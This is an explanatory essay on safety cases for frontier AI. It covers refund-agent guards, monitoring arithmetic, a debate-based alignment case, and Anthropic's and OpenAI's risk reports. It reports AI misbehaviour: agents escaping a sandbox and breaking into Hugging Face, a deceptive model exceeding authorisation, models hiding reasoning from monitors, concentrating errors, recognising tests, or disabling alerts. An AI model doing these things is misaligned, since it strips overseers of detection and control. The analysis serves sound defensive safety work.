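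Many safety engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. The calculations can still help identify which component most needs better evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommended the older methods only for such comparisons.

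### Have AI safety cases left safety engineering behind?

Feakins, Habli and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI have departed from the practice they are said to follow. They write that the success of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which supporters often cite, is no reason to use them for AI if developers leave out the methods that made them work.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one check among many. An AI developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has done only the last part of this work. They warn that the result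 may be "paper safety", a document produced only to approve a decision already made.

They also find mistakes in how AI researchers use the notation. For example, in the template that Barrett and colleagues used, evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues' version includes one.

The refund agent example supports the main complaint. The best-supported claim in its safety case is that refunds are capped, and the cap exists because the owners chose to put a separate program between the model and the payment service. No amount of testing on a finished agent without that program could have established the same claim.

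Feakins and colleagues propose that developers start by identifying hazards and assessing how likely and severe the harm from each would be. They should eliminate a hazard if possible, and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. A hazard log records what they did, and a named person takes responsibility for accepting the risk that remains. For a model that might help people make weapons, developers could examine its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and then add safeguards for the requests it still answers.

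One sketch of a safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation, which resembles claim-based diagrams but has goals in place of claims. The top goal is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two hazards: that the model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and that it helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

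This is only an illustration, but it lacks a premise by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, because the top goal doesn't follow unless these two hazards are the only routes to catastrophe. Established industries can draw on decades of accidents when they list hazards, but Feakins and colleagues concede that it is still unclear which hazards a frontier AI case should cover.

They also discuss what to do if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction. If extinction counts as infinitely severe, any chance of it makes the risk infinite. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets developers stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability outweighs any finite cost, so developers could never stop. To use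 the principle, they would have to put a finite value on the harm.

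## Safety arguments that allow for a false assumption

The refund agent's safety case depends on predictions about customers and the model, any of which may be wrong. The owners can look for more evidence that the predictions are right, or they can reduce the harm a wrong prediction would do. A calculation shows how much they would gain from each.

### How much risk a doubtful assumption adds

Let A be an assumption that a safety argument needs, such as that real requests resemble the tested ones. The total risk of serious harm is

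P(A) × (risk if A is true) + P(not A) × (risk if A is false).

Suppose A has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and the chance of serious harm within a year is 0.01 per cent if A is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The table shows the total risk for these invented numbers and how three changes would affect it. A "breach" means that A turns out to be false.

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
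| A perfect proof of safety that assumes A | 1.00% |
| Evidence that lowers the chance of a breach to 0.5% | 0.11% |
| A monitor that detects 90% of breaches and stops the system in time | 0.11% |

Nearly all the risk comes from breaches of A, so even a perfect proof that assumes A barely reduces the total. Strong evidence for A would help a great deal, but it may not exist if A is about future customers or a model's hidden behaviour. The monitor helps as much as that evidence would, without making A more likely to be true.

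The monitor's figure depends on the assumption that the monitor detects harmful breaches as reliably as harmless ones. In this example, a fifth of breaches lead to serious harm. If the tenth that the monitor misses were all harmful, the total risk would be 0.51 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure is usually a judgement. Estimates from 1 to 20 per cent would put the total risk between 0.21 and 4.0 per cent without the monitor, and between 0.03 and 0.41 per cent with it. Owners who would accept a risk of 0.5 per cent could therefore use the monitored system without settling which estimate is right.

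### Restricting use to tested conditions

Developers can make a breach less likely by using the system only in the conditions they tested, which engineers call the operational design domain. For a self-driving car, this might be certain roads in dry weather. The shop could let the agent handle only orders under $200 with no earlier refund, and send everything else to staff. A conventional program can check the order record against both limits, so if the records are correct, the owners could prove that the agent never handles an order outside them.

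This works only if there is a way to check whether a request is within the limits. A price limit is easy to check, but a condition such as "similar to the messages in the tests" is hard. A developer might use a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the detector itself has no guarantee. The developer can measure how often it wrongly flags familiar inputs, because the tests contain plenty of them. Measuring how often it misses unfamiliar ones would require a random sample of inputs that nobody has foreseen.

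A deductive guarantee would require the agent to respond correctly to every message that the detector accepts. If the detector accepts ordinary free text, proving this is nearly as hard as proving the original claim about the agent.

A change in the mix of requests can also be impossible to detect from any single request. "Please refund the scarf" looks the same whether or not the customer has already had a refund on that order. In the earlier example, second part-refunds made up 0.1 per cent of the tests and 5 per cent of real requests. Owners who counted them would expect about 0.2 in 200 requests and find about 10, a clear warning. But the faulty agent would already have overpaid about 10 times, and the owners would have had to know which kind of request to count.

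The earlier limit of 2a − 1 on the difference between failure rates doesn't solve this, because it depends on the best possible detector for telling real requests from tested ones, and nobody knows how close an actual detector comes to that.

### Guards around an untrusted component

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) assumes that the AI component will sometimes fail. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can yet understand such a component well enough to show that it has few faults, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They recommend surrounding the AI component with simpler parts, called guards, which engineers can build and check by conventional methods. The safety of the whole system then requires only weak assumptions about the AI. The refund gate is one such guard.

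Many guards need accurate information about their surroundings, and getting it can be as hard as the task they are guarding. Suppose a self-driving car has a guard that brakes for stationary obstacles. A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration b stops within v²/(2b), which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second if b is 8 metres per second squared. Proving that the car stops in time takes one line of physics, given the correct distance to the obstacle. But if the guard gets this distance from the neural network that steers the car, and the network misclassifies a white lorry as bright sky, neither the guard nor the network will brake.

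Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to rely less on such perception, including using different kinds of perception and narrowing the conditions in which each has to work. A guard that uses AI can have a simpler guard of its own, and so on until the last one is conventional. But the last guard will often enforce a cruder rule. For example, a radar that triggers the brakes may stop the car from hitting a lorry but be unable to tell a child from a cardboard box.

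The shop has the same difficulty with returned goods. If a second language model checks the customer's photograph of a parcel, a doctored photograph may fool both models. A scanner in the warehouse would be a better safeguard because it uses different evidence.

A guard also needs a precise rule, so it can enforce a cap on refunds but cannot currently enforce a requirement that answers be harmless.

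### Safeguards that fail for different reasons

A second monitor that also detects 90 per cent of breaches would lower the total risk in the example from 0.11 to about 0.02 per cent if the two monitors' mistakes are independent. If both miss the same breaches, the second adds nothing. There may also be breaches that no monitor of that type can detect. If these make up 5 per cent of all breaches, the total risk can't fall below about 0.06 per cent, however many such monitors the developers add.

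Developers need evidence about why each safeguard fails, as well as how often. Monitors from different suppliers or teams can still fail together if they all read the same log. A model that omits incriminating information from its written reasoning could get past every monitor that relies on that reasoning.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Withdrawing a system after a breach works only if the alarm comes before the harm and stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe for a train but not for an aircraft in mid-air. The shop can switch off its agent as long as it still has enough staff to handle refunds.

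According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models.

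OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a separate incident in September, the monitoring flagged a model that had reached the internet within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

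These response times are good for an attack that takes a day, but not for one that takes ten minutes. The replay is also weak evidence about detection in general, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring partly in response to the attack. Developers could estimate the detection rate by planting breaches. If the monitor caught 29 out of 29, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it detects over 90 per cent of breaches like those. A new kind of breach might still be harder to detect.

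Withdrawal can also give developers time to improve the safety case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited number of staff had used. The model failed in ways that pre-release tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. This approach is acceptable only if the company can tolerate the failures that reveal the problem.

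### Limiting the harm from each failure

If the agent can refund at most $200 at a time and staff check its decisions after every 50 refunds, a sudden fault can cost at most $10,000 before the next check. Paul Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting generalises this. The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at risk, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the system is retrained.

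In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on such a setting. They outline how a company might one day argue that an AI agent won't sabotage the research it does for the company, for example by faking results. The agent may be better at the research than the people checking it, so its developers train it through debate. One model breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another assigns a probability to each. A model that imitates human judges settles the smallest questions, and training rewards the debaters based on its judgments. The debate's designers aim to make honesty the best strategy for both debaters.

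The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the models close to the best possible play.
2. Models that play this well answer wrongly in only a small share of cases.
3. This share stays below a limit ε in use, because training continues.
4. Errors at the rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

To support the last claim, the developers run the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours, the agent sends back a document like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A checking model then debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate gives little protection if the checking model makes the same mistake each time.

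The table lists some of the assumptions and what follows if each is false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The models try every strategy that training would reward highly | Training may settle on dishonest play, so ε is no longer a reliable limit |
| Human judgements have no large systematic errors | Training rewards some wrong answers |
| Small changes in the probabilities don't change the result | The debate gives no answer, which is safe but not useful |
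| A few errors can't do serious harm | Retraining may come too late |
| The data centre is secure | The agent can cause harm outside it |

The third row is a well-chosen assumption because, if it fails, the developers get no answer rather than a false one. The first row is a major gap, since Buhl and colleagues don't know how to show that a model isn't deliberately avoiding some strategies. They say that nobody can yet make a strong argument from their sketch. In high-stakes use, the developers would also need a guarantee that the model will keep behaving well after training.

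A low error rate is also less reassuring if the model chooses when to make its errors. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and serious harm requires five errors in one run. If errors are independent, about 0.4 per cent of runs will have at least five. An agent that concentrates its errors could make five per run in 20 per cent of runs and none in the others, and still have the same error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that a model uses its errors in the most harmful way possible.

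### Claiming less and reopening the case

The owners could also limit their safety claim to the next three months. Customers have less time to change their habits in three months than in three years, so the assumption about them is more likely to hold. But when the three months are over, someone must stop using the agent or renew the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how such claims can support each other. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident, from examining a design, that it has no faults. A statistical result then lets them expect about ten times as many hours without a failure as they have already seen. If a new type of aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to support a claim that the first year will also be free of failures. If it is, that year's record supports a larger claim about the second.

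The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes the earliest users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but say the risk is acceptable in every period. The method requires high initial confidence in the design, so it suits the gate but not the language model, as does Rushby's calculation for aircraft software.

A safety case can be reopened after an incident as well as on a set date. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and can order repairs after much smaller incidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Bishop in which repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the planes keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This approach relies on minor failures giving warning of major ones. An AI system that hides its faults until it can do serious harm may give no such warning.

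The refund agent's case already lapses if the model, its tools or the refund policy changes. The owners could also reopen it after the first confirmed overpayment. They need a fixed review date too, because customers' habits may change without any single event to prompt a review. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about "paper safety" applies if nobody has the authority to switch off the agent when a review goes badly.

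### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's risk reports make limited claims that outsiders can examine. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument and asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected to be "load-bearing". METR was unable to publish the answers, so readers have to trust its judgement of them.

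Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases part of its argument about sabotage on what to expect before testing, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. It also relies on an alignment assessment, which found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Both the assessment and the experience with earlier models would be weaker evidence if the models behaved well because they recognised the tests.

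METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate report about Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. In the February report, Anthropic also argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, although the risk may still be very low. METR (2026) also promised a further review if later changes to the public report affected its opinion.

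Reports about fast-changing systems soon go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only from 16 February to 16 March. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, which he considers a long gap at the current pace. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that report but had not.

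### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases before a model is finished. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

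The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main safeguards, each with its own assumption:

- **Alignment training** should avoid rewarding models for cheating. It assumes that the graders recognise cheating. If they don't, training will reinforce it.
- **Containment** should keep the model in its sandbox. Developers test it by having versions of the model attack it, which assumes that those versions are as good at escaping as the model still in training.
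- **Monitoring** should detect harmful actions in time to pause the run. It assumes that the actions or the model's reasoning show signs of the problem.

The guidelines also say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to hide its intentions, and an attempt to improve alignment would weaken the monitoring.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says that a training run should pause automatically if a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long. The safety argument then doesn't have to assume that someone is awake to respond, although a model that disabled the alert would also prevent the pause. Several senior managers should each be able to veto a run. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model to produce data or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects.

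In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi worries about relying on a list of known risks, and thinks that even the full list wouldn't be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted breach as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is a sensible trigger for a review, because a blocked attempt provides evidence, before any harm occurs, that the alignment assumption is false.

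The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, extends the approach to later stages, with a safety review before each. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access, so the argument depends more on its hardest assumption just as the model becomes able to affect more people. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised.

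In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that subversive reasoning would be detectable. If such reasoning isn't detectable, observing no attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

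OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without its perplexity triggering a review, so the other evaluations would have to detect the change.
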